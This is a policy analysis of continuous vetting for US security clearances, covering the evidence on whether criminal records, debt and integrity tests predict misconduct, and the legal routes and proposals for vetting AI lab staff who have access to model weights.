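In a continuous vetting pilot, analysts run the checks on people whose next reinvestigation may be years away, then count how many have an arrest or a bad debt that nobody reported. The count can show how much periodic reinvestigation was missing, and it is a fair test of whether clearance holders report their own problems. It gives little evidence of how many of them were dangerous, because anyone with a serious problem gets a warning, extra monitoring or a revocation, and nobody sees what they would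 have done if left alone.

The Pentagon could have learned more by comparing the 100,000 people in the pilots with the millions of clearance holders who, for several years, were not enrolled. If it had picked the 100,000 by lottery, it could have compared later security violations in the two groups. It appears never to have published such a comparison, and it can't do one now, because agencies had enrolled the entire national security workforce by the end of 2022. The staff still to be enrolled are in low-risk jobs without access to secrets, so they can't serve as a comparison group.

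### What the alert counts measure

The Performance Accountability Council publishes a quarterly count of alerts from DCSA's service. It separates "reported" alerts, which the person or someone else had already disclosed, from "actionable" ones, which were new to the government. An alert about a previously unknown unpaid bill therefore counts as "actionable" even if an analyst closes the case the same day without taking action.

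The number of alerts has risen steeply, and growth in enrolment can explain only a little of the increase, although ClearanceJobs' *Clearance Reform Progress Report Shows Improvement on Key Metrics, New NBIS Timelines* (2024) links the two. Cattler (2024), then DCSA's director, told the Senate that the agency had continuously vetted over 3.8 million people in 2023, so enrolment grew by about 10 per cent between then and fiscal 2025. Over roughly the same period, by the figures Czyz gave Congress, alerts that needed review rose from about 30,000 a quarter to more than 100,000, or from about 8 per 1,000 people each quarter to about 24.

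Misconduct among cleared staff is very unlikely to have tripled in two years. DCSA may have added data sources, lowered the threshold for an alert or changed what it counts. The increase in alerts is therefore not evidence that staff behavior is getting worse or that vetting is getting better at finding people who pose a serious risk.

Arrests probably account for a small part of the total. ClearanceJobs' blog, citing DCSA, reported that 602,000 people were enrolled in Rap Back, the FBI's fingerprint-based notification service, and that they had generated 2,232 alerts by that point in 2024. That is about one alert for every 270 people enrolled.

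As a rough estimate, one alert in 50 was serious enough in fiscal 2025 to lead to an investigation focused on a specific issue in someone's case. Overbaugh counted 7,600 of these investigations that year. The estimate assumes that alerts ran at 100,000 a quarter all year and that every one of those investigations began with an alert. The share may be higher now, since the number of pending follow-up cases tripled during one quarter of 2026. The other alerts weren't necessarily false alarms, because they may have needed only a phone call or a police report.

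These sources don't show how many people lost their clearances. DCSA's fact sheet gives 722,800 adjudications for the year, but neither it nor Overbaugh's testimony shows how many went against the person or separates decisions prompted by alerts from decisions about new applicants. Even a good count of revocations would have limits, because a revocation is an adjudicator's prediction, which only a later betrayal or clean record could confirm or refute.

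### Three years sooner, seven years sooner

The government's main claim for continuous vetting is that it reveals problems sooner. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the Department of Defense found that potentially adverse information now arrives three years sooner on average for people with Top Secret clearances, and seven years sooner for people with Secret ones.

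The council's figures of three and seven years are also a little larger than one would expect. An arrest on a random date would come to light at the next reinvestigation, after an average of two and a half years under a five-year cycle or five years under a ten-year cycle. Even a system that found every arrest instantly would save only that much time. The council doesn't explain its calculation. The difference may be due to the backlog, which made many reinvestigations late, or alerts may be concentrated among people who got their clearances recently and so would have had longer to wait.

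The comparison also seems to assume that the government would otherwise have learned nothing until the next reinvestigation. If someone reported an arrest the next morning, the automated check saved no time.

Automated checks still clearly find an arrest sooner than a reinvestigation would, but it is harder to tell how much finding it sooner helps.

Doctors who evaluate cancer screening call this difficulty lead-time bias. Suppose a tumour will kill a patient at 70. If she is diagnosed at 67, after symptoms appear, she survives for three years after diagnosis. If a scan finds the tumour at 62, she survives for eight. Screening appears to have added five years to her life, but she dies at 70 either way. Researchers therefore compare death rates in screened and unscreened groups instead of counting years from diagnosis.

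The same thing can happen with a clearance. Suppose an analyst goes bankrupt in 2026 and will sell documents in 2028. Under the old system, an investigator would have found the bankruptcy in 2033. Under continuous vetting, DCSA would learn of it within weeks and could record that it found the problem seven years earlier. But if the adjudicator accepts that a divorce caused the bankruptcy and lets the analyst keep his access, the analyst will still sell the documents in 2028.

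Early detection gave the adjudicator a chance to act that the old system would not have given, because an investigator arriving in 2033 would have been too late to prevent anything. The value of the seven years gained depends on how often adjudicators use that chance on the right people, which the average in the transition report doesn't measure.

Cancer screening also finds tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and vetting must find many more such cases, because nearly all clearance holders who go bankrupt would never sell a document. An average gain in speed across all alerts therefore comes almost entirely from earlier alerts about people who were not going to betray anyone.

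DCSA has also cited individual successes. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an alert about a clearance holder with ties to known or suspected terrorists. DCSA validated the alert eight years before the person's next reinvestigation, and an arrest followed after the agency coordinated with law enforcement. William Lietzau, then the agency's director, concluded that "continuous vetting is working".

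This case is better evidence than an average because the alert led to a person who may have been dangerous losing access. But continuous vetting searches databases that other people have filled. Some part of the government must already have suspected this person, and might have made the arrest without DCSA. The alert's clearest contribution would have been to link a suspect in one database to a clearance in another, which is useful because agencies have failed to do it before.

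Official accounts often go further. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, the checks help DCSA deal with personnel problems "before they become larger problems". This is plausible for debt or drinking, where early help often works, but it describes the programme's purpose and is not a finding. There is also some reason to be wary of DCSA's own assessments. Overbaugh told Congress that earlier leaders' testimony had been "too rosy" and that they had focused more on marketing than on delivering value, though he was talking about the agency's progress with the reform and its computer system, not about whether alerts prevent harm.

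### The long wait for performance measures

In 2017, GAO recommended that ODNI develop performance measures for continuous evaluation. ODNI agreed, but put off the work until the programme was fully in place. In December 2021, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the measures by law. According to MeriTalk, ODNI replied that it had already developed some measures, which covered the programme's "process, outputs, and outcomes".

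ODNI had a reasonable argument for waiting, since early results from an incomplete system could have been misleading. But because it waited until everyone was enrolled, it had no unenrolled group for comparison.

The government has since put a lot of effort into measuring vetting, mostly its speed. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY2023 Q4 Personnel Vetting* (2023) announced new guidance on how agencies should collect and report their figures. The standards behind the guidance start timing earlier and make other improvements, but even the timing data remained poor. GAO traced some of the errors it found in figures from 2024 to a miscalculation by DCSA.

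The Performance Accountability Council's report for spring 2026 still contains no measure of how many alerts from continuous vetting led to a revocation, or of security violations among the people being checked. The Council judged risk management by the share of people enrolled in continuous vetting and by whether agencies had met their deadlines. The report also gives the proportion of questionnaires rejected for errors (2.9 per cent) and sets December 2027 as the date for DCSA to start surveying people about their experience of being vetted.

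Enrolment figures may overstate how much checking takes place. In March 2025, more than 53,700 people in public trust positions were enrolled in continuous vetting, but DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that not all enrolled personnel were being continuously vetted.

The contractors who asked DCSA for more data in September 2026 have about 948,000 employees enrolled in the system, roughly a quarter of the total. Jamison's account suggests they mainly wanted to know how long alerts take to resolve. If the extra information DCSA is collecting includes the final decision in each case, and the agency publishes the totals by type of alert, outsiders could finally see which kinds of record lead adjudicators to change their minds.

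### What agencies and contractors think

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports two 2024 surveys of users of the vetting system. All 45 departments and agencies surveyed replied, as did 48 per cent of the 626 contractors. The table shows whether respondents thought the reform had changed their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff.

| Effect on ability to manage risk | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
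|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

GAO weighted the contractors' answers to represent contractors in general, with a margin of error of up to six percentage points for this question. GAO chose the agencies itself. They employ about 80 per cent of federal personnel, but their answers can't be generalised to other agencies.

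Agencies valued continuous vetting more than their answers to the question in the table suggest. At least 31 of the 45 wrote that continuous vetting, Rap Back or ODNI's automated checks had reduced risk, saved money or helped in some other way. The question was about new staff, but continuous vetting mainly concerns people who already have jobs. It helps with new staff mainly when they transfer from another agency that has been checking them.

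Contractors may have been less impressed partly because they get less information. A security officer who never learns how an alert was resolved has little reason to think it made anyone safer. An estimated 35 per cent of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert, and 52 per cent had similar difficulty with background investigations.

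These are opinions from organisations that had spent years and a lot of money on the reform. An official who gets an alert within days instead of years will naturally feel more in control of risk, and could say so truthfully even if the number of leaks hadn't changed. GAO must repeat the survey every two years until 2029. It would learn more by also asking each agency how many security violations it had recorded, and how many of those involved people with earlier alerts.

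### Recruits and employees with criminal records

Employers outside the clearance system have sometimes hired people whom a strict screen would reject, which lets researchers see how those people do on the job. The armed forces are the best source of this data. Wiskoff found that in the early 1980s, recruits who needed a waiver for past arrests or drug use were no more likely than others to be discharged as unsuitable.

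Larger studies followed, after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led the armed forces to grant many more waivers. The Associated Press reported in 2008 on an Army study of more than 270,000 soldiers who enlisted between 2003 and 2006, including about 18,000 with waivers for past misconduct. About 6 per cent of the soldiers with waivers left because of misconduct, compared with about 3.5 per cent of the rest. But those with waivers who stayed became sergeants about four months sooner. In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (2018), Lundquist, Pager and Strader followed 1.3 million enlistees from 2002 to 2009. People with felony-level records were no more likely than other enlistees to leave early for poor performance, and they were promoted faster and to higher ranks.

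The forces had reviewed each of these recruits individually before granting a waiver, so the results don't apply to everyone with a criminal record. They are fairly relevant to the whole-person concept, under which an adjudicator can clear someone with a conviction after looking at the rest of the file. People who pass such a review can evidently make good soldiers, but they are still more likely than their colleagues to get into trouble.

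The Army's figures imply that a record raised the risk of a misconduct discharge by about 70 per cent. There is no particular reason to think it would raise the risk of betrayal by the same proportion, since soldiers are usually discharged for things like drug use and absence, which have little in common with spying. If it did, and one in 10,000 people without records betrayed a secret, then about one in 6,000 people with records would, and an agency would have to turn away nearly 6,000 of them to stop one betrayal.

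*Criminal Background and Job Performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) found something similar in the private sector, using a hiring consultancy's data on about 59,000 people who had taken jobs in American call centres. Employees with criminal records were no more likely than others to be dismissed and much less likely to resign, presumably because they had fewer other offers. They were slightly more likely to be dismissed for misconduct in sales jobs, but not in customer service. Sales staff may have more to gain by cheating. If so, a criminal record could matter more in jobs with greater temptation, such as those with access to valuable secrets.

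All of these people had been hired by someone who thought they were worth the risk. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) avoided some of that problem by using a group that researchers had followed since early childhood in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of this group, 930 answered questions at age 26 about their behaviour at work, such as stealing from an employer or fighting with colleagues. Those diagnosed as teenagers with conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression and rule-breaking, reported worse behaviour than the rest, but those with convictions from before they started work did not.

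The participants reported their own behaviour, so the result depends on their honesty, and presumably few of them had access to anything as valuable as a state secret. But the result still raises a problem for Guideline J, which covers criminal conduct, because a conviction shows that the police caught someone and may be a poor guide to how that person usually behaves.

### Misconduct in the same line of work

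Past behaviour predicts better when it closely resembles the behaviour an employer is worried about. American financial advisers have to disclose customer complaints, regulatory penalties and similar events on a public register. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses that register to cover more than a million advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

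On those figures, 7 per cent of advisers were responsible for about a third of new misconduct. That is a much stronger signal than any of the studies of criminal records found. Regulators and customers may watch advisers with a record more closely, which would exaggerate the signal, but probably not by a factor of five.

Financial advisers are more like clearance holders than people who answer phones are, because advisers and clearance holders both look after something valuable for someone who can't easily check on them. The finding supports Guideline K, which covers earlier mishandling of protected information, and would support acting on warnings like the ones Teixeira's supervisors had. But advisers with clean records committed two thirds of new misconduct. Most spies commit espionage during only one period of their lives, so there is usually no earlier offence of the same kind to find.

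### Debt

Researchers disagree about whether a bad credit history predicts misconduct at work. In *The Relationship between Financial History and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, Oppler, Lyons and colleagues (2008) examined the records of 2,519 employees and found that those with financial problems were significantly more likely to have misbehaved at work.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012) compared employees' actual credit scores with their supervisors' ratings. Employees with higher scores were more conscientious and did their jobs better, but were no less likely to break rules. The same year, in *Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?*, Bryan and Palmer found that credit histories predicted neither.

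The two studies that found no link between debt and misconduct each had fewer than 200 employees. Samples that small often miss correlations weaker than about 0.2, and a real link could easily be weaker than that. The larger study therefore deserves more weight, though it can't show whether debt leads people to misbehave or whether the same carelessness causes both.

The best evidence that financial strain itself leads to misconduct again concerns financial advisers. *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (Dimmock, Gerken and Van Alfen, 2021) compared advisers who worked for the same firm and lived in the same postal district, and so faced similar local conditions. Those whose homes lost more value committed more misconduct. The pattern also held for misconduct against customers in other states, so it wasn't just the result of local clients losing money and complaining more.

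This fits Ames's case, and it favours checking people's finances repeatedly over checking them once at hiring. It also exposes a gap in the checks, because credit reports don't show a fall in the value of someone's house. Someone could lose most of their savings in a falling market and keep a perfect credit score until they missed a payment. Far more people in debt will cheat a client than sell secrets, because cheating a client solves a money problem directly, whereas selling secrets means finding a foreign buyer and risking decades in prison.

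### Integrity tests

Some private employers give applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire about honesty. Some include direct questions about the applicant's attitudes to theft and past thefts, while others measure related personality traits such as self-control. The clearance process has no real equivalent, but these tests are the most thoroughly studied attempt to predict dishonesty at work.

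*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies. Test scores had a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct at work, after a correction for how imprecisely employers measure it. That would make integrity tests one of the better predictors available, but the result depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. The correlation was 0.42 when employees described their own behaviour, 0.15 when the researchers used employers' records, and 0.11 when supervisors or other people reported it.

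If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means that about 64 per cent of people with above-average scores behave better than average. With a correlation of 0.15, the share is 55 per cent, and with no correlation it would be 50 per cent.

Publishers of the tests can reasonably object that employers' records miss most theft, so the lower figure partly reflects bad records. Self-reports inflate the figure, because someone willing to admit to stealing on a test is also willing to admit it in a survey, and the two answers will agree even if the test can't identify a thief who lies. An earlier and larger review by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) was much more favourable to the tests overall, but still found a correlation of only about 0.13 between test scores and theft detected by someone other than the thief.

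A shop assistant who thinks that everyone takes things home now and then may say so on a questionnaire, but screening for espionage has to catch people who lie. Montes, whom Cuba had trained to pass a polygraph before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, would have known which answers to give.

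## Whether AI lab staff could be vetted: law, capacity and proposals

An AI lab can give an applicant an integrity test or buy a commercial background check on her, but it can't get her a security clearance unless a government agency needs her to see classified information. Agencies have no such need for most people who work with model weights.

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. An AI lab's own model weights normally meet none of these conditions. The main exception to this rule is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who develops it. The government also investigates some people who will never have access to classified information, such as those in public trust positions, but only for its own jobs and contracts.

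A lab that wants its staff vetted could take on classified work or vet them itself. The government could also extend its checks to private employees whose work doesn't involve government secrets.

### Classified contracts

Employees of defence companies get clearances through the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush set up in 1993. Before a company can join, an agency or a contractor already in the programme has to sponsor it for work that involves classified information. DCSA then checks whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company, and clears its senior managers. After that the company can put forward employees who need access for the work. The programme's rules forbid it to clear others in case they are needed later.

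The largest labs could easily find a sponsor for clearances. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a contract covers only the people who work on it, and they may not be the people with access to the lab's most valuable weights. If an agency has a lab train a model further on classified data, the new weights become classified and the engineers who handle them need clearances. The original commercial model stays unclassified, as does the work of everyone else with access to it.

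Only American citizens can hold a clearance, apart from rare limited authorisations for foreigners with special expertise. This rule would exclude many of the people a lab most needs to vet. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, though some of them will be American citizens.

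Clearances also last only as long as the government wants the work done. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policy on AI in national security, unless the agencies grant a temporary waiver. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A lab that relied on classified contracts to have its staff vetted could therefore lose that vetting in a dispute over how the government uses its products, for example in autonomous weapons.

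A few people at a lab could get clearances without any contract. Executive Order 13549 set up a programme in 2010 for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private organisations. An agency can, for example, sponsor a company's head of security so that she can be briefed on a foreign hacking campaign. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the government should speed up these clearances for important people in the AI industry. But the programme is for people who need classified information, and an engineer who maintains a training cluster may not need any.

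Nevo also proposes a more drastic solution, in which the government would own highly secure AI data centres and run them jointly with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. As the owner, the government could admit only vetted people, whether or not anything inside was classified. Nevo expects such facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, so vetting alone would not justify building one.

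### Government checks on private employees

The government already requires checks on some private employees who handle no secrets, because what they do handle could kill a lot of people.

The operator of a commercial nuclear power plant must investigate anyone who will enter the protected area without an escort. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules (10 CFR Part 73) require it to verify the person's identity and recent employment, check their credit history, speak to references and arrange a psychological assessment. The operator also submits the person's fingerprints through the commission to the FBI, which returns any criminal record. A company official then decides whether to allow the person in unescorted.

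Colleagues and supervisors at the plant must report worrying behaviour. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for certain jobs. These include administering the plant's computer networks, which is about the closest job in the nuclear industry to infrastructure work at an AI lab.

The FBI checks people who work with anthrax, Ebola and other listed pathogens and toxins. It compares their details and fingerprints with its databases and looks for disqualifying facts that Congress has specified, such as a conviction for a serious crime, illegal drug use or a dishonourable discharge. The check doesn't require interviews with neighbours. The health or agriculture department then refuses access or grants it for up to three years.

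This quick check for known problems would not catch a scientist who had a grudge but a clean record. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The government later required laboratories to assess, and keep monitoring, the suitability of staff who handle the most dangerous biological agents.

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program is much more demanding. It covers people, many of them employed by private contractors, who have access to nuclear weapons, certain nuclear materials and related facilities. They must hold a Q clearance. Every year they also go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychological component, a management evaluation and a security review, and they are subject to random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who thinks someone has become unsafe can take them off the work immediately, before the department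 establishes the facts.

| | Nuclear power plants | Dangerous pathogens | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The plant operator, with criminal records from the FBI | The FBI, plus the laboratory for the most dangerous agents | Supervisors, doctors, managers and security officials |
| Who decides | An official at the company | The health or agriculture department | An Energy Department official |
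| What appeal | An impartial review by the company's management | A written appeal to the department | A hearing before a departmental judge, then a senior official's decision |
| Open to non-citizens | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for some nationalities | Generally no, because of the Q clearance |

The nuclear plant rules would be the easiest to adapt for AI labs. The company makes the decision and knows which of its jobs are sensitive, while the government supplies records it couldn't otherwise get. The FBI generally shares criminal records with private employers only where a law authorises it, and Congress passed such a law for nuclear plants in 1986. Nevo suggests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American companies from attack, should work with DCSA on screening for AI staff. This might need exceptions to employment law, and he cites the nuclear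 regulator as a precedent for them.

Power companies need a government licence and pathogen laboratories must register with the government, so both could lose that status if they skip the checks. The comparison with AI labs is weaker here, because a frontier developer doesn't need federal permission to train a model. Congress could still require labs to vet their staff, or it could open FBI records to labs that volunteer. But a voluntary scheme would appeal most to labs that already take security seriously, and a thief could target the least protected lab with a comparable model.

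Workers might also dislike the nuclear rules more than their employers would. Nuclear operators share information about people they have refused, so one refusal can hurt someone's job prospects across the industry. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI labs, a researcher who failed vetting at one of them under similar rules, and could appeal only to that company's management, might have to leave the field.

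The Human Reliability Program has the best appeal process and the closest supervision. Labs could copy its annual reviews for a small number of people without copying the rest of the program. Random drug tests would be hard to justify for 5,000 programmers but may be easier to justify for the 20 people who hold the encryption keys.

### What a lab can do by itself

A lab can check its staff on its own initiative, but employment law limits how. Just Security notes that most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is the main obstacle. The act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must explain in writing what the inquiry will cover, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report.

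The act also restricts what the report can include. The firm can't report convictions more than seven years old unless a government regulator requires the employer to check for them. It can't include a damaging remark from an interview unless it has corroborated the remark or got it from the best possible source. Government investigators don't have to meet that standard, and much of what they collect is one person's opinion of another.

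Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that candidates' right to a copy of the report can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He thinks companies shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. His objection is reasonable if the assessment would reveal that the company suspects the candidate's flatmate of being a spy. But companies can include a false degree, an undisclosed company directorship or a large debt in a report that the candidate reads, and she may have a good explanation. The government itself gives a statement of reasons to people it refuses a clearance.

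A lab could avoid some of these rules by using its own investigators, although it would normally still have to give people copies of the public records it found. Other Californian laws would apply whoever did the work:

- **Arrests.** An employer generally can't ask about an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction. A government adjudicator can consider a crime that nobody charged.
- **Cannabis.** An employer can't ask an applicant about past use, unless the job requires a federal background investigation or a clearance.
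- **Credit.** California bans credit checks for most jobs but allows them for people with access to trade secrets, which should cover anyone who handles weights.
- **Politics.** An employer can't control its staff's political activities, so it would have to be careful with anything like the government's guideline on allegiance.

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, can test a person it has reason to suspect. The ban probably also covers eye-tracking systems such as EyeDetect, because the act includes similar devices that yield an opinion about someone's honesty. Government agencies are exempt, and can also test the employees of some intelligence and defence contractors. Because the polygraph is poor at screening, labs lose less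 from this ban than from the others.

Disability law prohibits employers from asking about an applicant's mental health before offering a job. After an offer, they can ask only if they ask everyone entering that kind of job the same questions, and they can withdraw the offer only for job-related reasons. AI labs would therefore have to rewrite much of the SF-86's psychological section before using it.

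Discrimination law causes the most difficulty, because the government's guidelines treat foreign relatives and foreign property as possible risks. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It exempts an employer that rejects someone who hasn't met a security requirement, but only if the government imposes the requirement under a statute or executive order. A defence contractor can rely on that exemption when DCSA refuses an engineer a clearance. A lab that rejected the same engineer under its own rules couldn't, and it could expect to be sued if those rules mainly excluded people with parents in China.

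A separate immigration law bars employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents over their citizenship status, except where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas don't have this protection, but they can still bring a claim of national origin discrimination.

A lab can still ask hard questions about conduct, such as whether an applicant has ever been paid by a foreign government, has taken confidential files from an employer, or has other work that conflicts with the job. If the lab asks everyone the same questions and can explain how each relates to protecting the model weights, its legal risk should be fairly low.

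### A private imitation of the clearance system

The most detailed plan for private vetting is in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI labs to be able to withstand the world's most capable intelligence services by 2028 or 2029. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND published in 2024. The standard is designed to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend on a single operation. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they and their companies don't necessarily endorse it.

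Under the draft, a lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Each level would add obligations to those of the level below.

| Level | What staff at this level accept |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal record checks and audits of their accounts |
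| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with them and their references, notice of travel, and a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, special rules for custodians of weights, and restrictions after they leave |

Everyone, from level 1 up, would fill in a "Private SF-86" based on the government's questionnaire. The lab would screen them again every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, compared with every five years for the government's questionnaire. Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they would have to go in pairs.

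Thiergart and colleagues call the top level a "clearance", but it would not be a government clearance. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a lab's private version mostly risks being fired. The lab can call references and confirm a degree, but it can't check the applicant against intelligence agencies' files or government records of foreign travel. It would also be storing records of its staff's weaknesses, much like the files that hackers stole from OPM.

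The draft describes the five levels as the closest a private company can feasibly get to the clearance system. It lists as an open question whether private vetting is enough against such attackers, or whether labs would need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. Two further questions are how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws allow. The restrictions on departing staff may also face legal problems, because California doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

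The proposed levels are designed on the assumption that some people who pass the vetting will be untrustworthy. Any operation on the weights would require at least one level 5 custodian and a second authorised person. The draft says this matters particularly because private vetting is weak against a sophisticated adversary.

### Adapting the government's guidelines

The July 2026 Just Security article addresses a different concern. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

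The episode showed how quickly the government can shut out foreign employees as a group. American export rules already treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Chipmakers and aerospace companies follow these rules using technology control plans, which specify who may access which technology, and the article recommends that labs write their own.

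Vetting under such a plan would depend on what a person could do with their access:

- **Most staff** would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- **People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking,** would go through a review of their ties to certain foreign countries.
- **The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards** would face questions adapted from the SEAD 4 guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

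This has a big practical advantage over clearances because it gives foreign researchers a way to qualify. It also concentrates the most intrusive checks on a small group, which limits the cost and the number of honest people who come under suspicion.

The review of foreign ties needs more thought. The article borrows its test from an arms export rule written for foreign companies that receive American defence technology. The rule counts regular travel to the countries of concern and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese researcher who flies home every New Year and phones her mother on Sundays would meet both criteria. A lab that applied the test literally would reject many Chinese staff over ordinary family contact, which is close to the nationality ban the article opposes. Making allowances for families would require someone who could tell an ordinary family tie from a dangerous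 one, and experienced vetting staff disagree on how to draw that distinction.

Some cases would remain hard even with good vetting. Companies need a separate licence for each foreign employee who will see controlled technology, and Chinese nationals have no general exception like those for nationals of partner countries. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The article concludes that labs may have to keep some people away from work designed to draw weapons information out of a model, while letting them do other research.

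Just Security suggests that the government could get round the Californian law by keeping any sensitive intelligence to itself and sending the lab only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. The first idea would protect intelligence sources, but a manager who received an unexplained recommendation to refuse someone would almost always follow it, and the employee would have nothing to rebut. Contractors' employees who are denied a Secret clearance get reasons and can ask for a hearing, so it would be odd to give less protection to people who handle no classified information. An independent official who could see the intelligence and hear the employee's case would solve most of this problem.

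### Offers of help from Washington

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is the closest the government has come to offering vetting for lab staff. It directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to partner with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The help it lists includes sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises, improving data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

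The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form these partnerships. But the White House wrote that the partnerships "may" include the listed kinds of help, so the agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. It is unclear whether any partnership yet includes vetting. The memorandum also does not specify which staff would be eligible, what criteria would apply or whether people could challenge the result.

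A presidential memorandum can't amend a statute, so it doesn't give labs access to the FBI's criminal records or relieve them of their duties under employment law. Under existing law, the agencies could probably train a lab's investigators, warn the lab about foreign intelligence services' current recruitment methods, and check some agency records for an employee who consents in writing. The warnings might be more useful than the record checks to a lab whose security team has never dealt with a foreign intelligence service.

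ClearanceJobs describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act that calls for an "AI Security Playbook" on topics including the protection of model weights, insider threats and the adjudication of clearances. The provision directs the Director of National Intelligence to consult AI developers and researchers. ClearanceJobs sees this as a sign that AI security and clearance policy are converging, and expects demand for cleared AI specialists to surge. That may be right, but a playbook is guidance, so it wouldn't make a lab's employees eligible for clearances or give the lab access to any new records.

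All the proposals so far would make vetting stricter as access increases, and most would involve the government in vetting for the most sensitive jobs. None comes with the legal authority that nuclear plants have.

### Could DCSA handle the extra work?

Suppose the law changed and 5,000 people at AI labs needed a full investigation at the Top Secret level. DCSA did 142,800 of these in fiscal 2025, so the extra work would be:

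*5,000 ÷ 142,800 = 3.5 per cent of a year's Top Secret investigations*

Data from the Performance Accountability Council give a similar share. It counted 33,989 high-risk cases across the government in the last quarter of that fiscal year. That rate equals about 136,000 cases a year, and 5,000 would be 3.7 per cent of them. GAO found much of the government's clearance data unreliable, but even if the 142,800 figure were wrong by a fifth in either direction, the share would stay between about 2.9 and 4.4 per cent.

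The burden would be smaller after the first year. If a fifth of those 5,000 people left annually and were replaced, DCSA would have 1,000 new investigations a year, or 0.7 per cent. The initial number could also be much lower than 5,000, since the proposals reserve the deepest checks for a few jobs.

The calculation assumes that every case takes average effort, which is one of several ways it understates the work. Investigators would need more time for a researcher who grew up in Shanghai, studied in Zurich and worked in London than for a sergeant who has spent his life in Ohio. If each lab case took three times the usual effort, 5,000 of them would use as much capacity as 15,000 ordinary ones, or 10.5 per cent of the annual total. That would noticeably strain an agency whose queue had started growing again by mid-2026.

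It also counts only investigations, and adjudication now takes longer than investigation. By ClearanceJobs' figures, an average Top Secret case takes 97 days to investigate and another 126 to adjudicate. As recently as the last quarter of fiscal 2025, investigation took 168 of the 220 days in an average high-risk case, according to Jones's *What DCSA Actually Does*. Hiring more investigators for the labs would do little good if the finished cases then waited months for adjudication.

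Labs could let people start work before their investigations finish, as defence companies do. DCSA's fact sheet lists about 91,200 interim determinations for contractors' employees in fiscal 2025. But a lab that gave someone interim access to its weights would take much of the risk that the investigation was meant to reduce. Thiergart and colleagues would require extra safeguards during this period.

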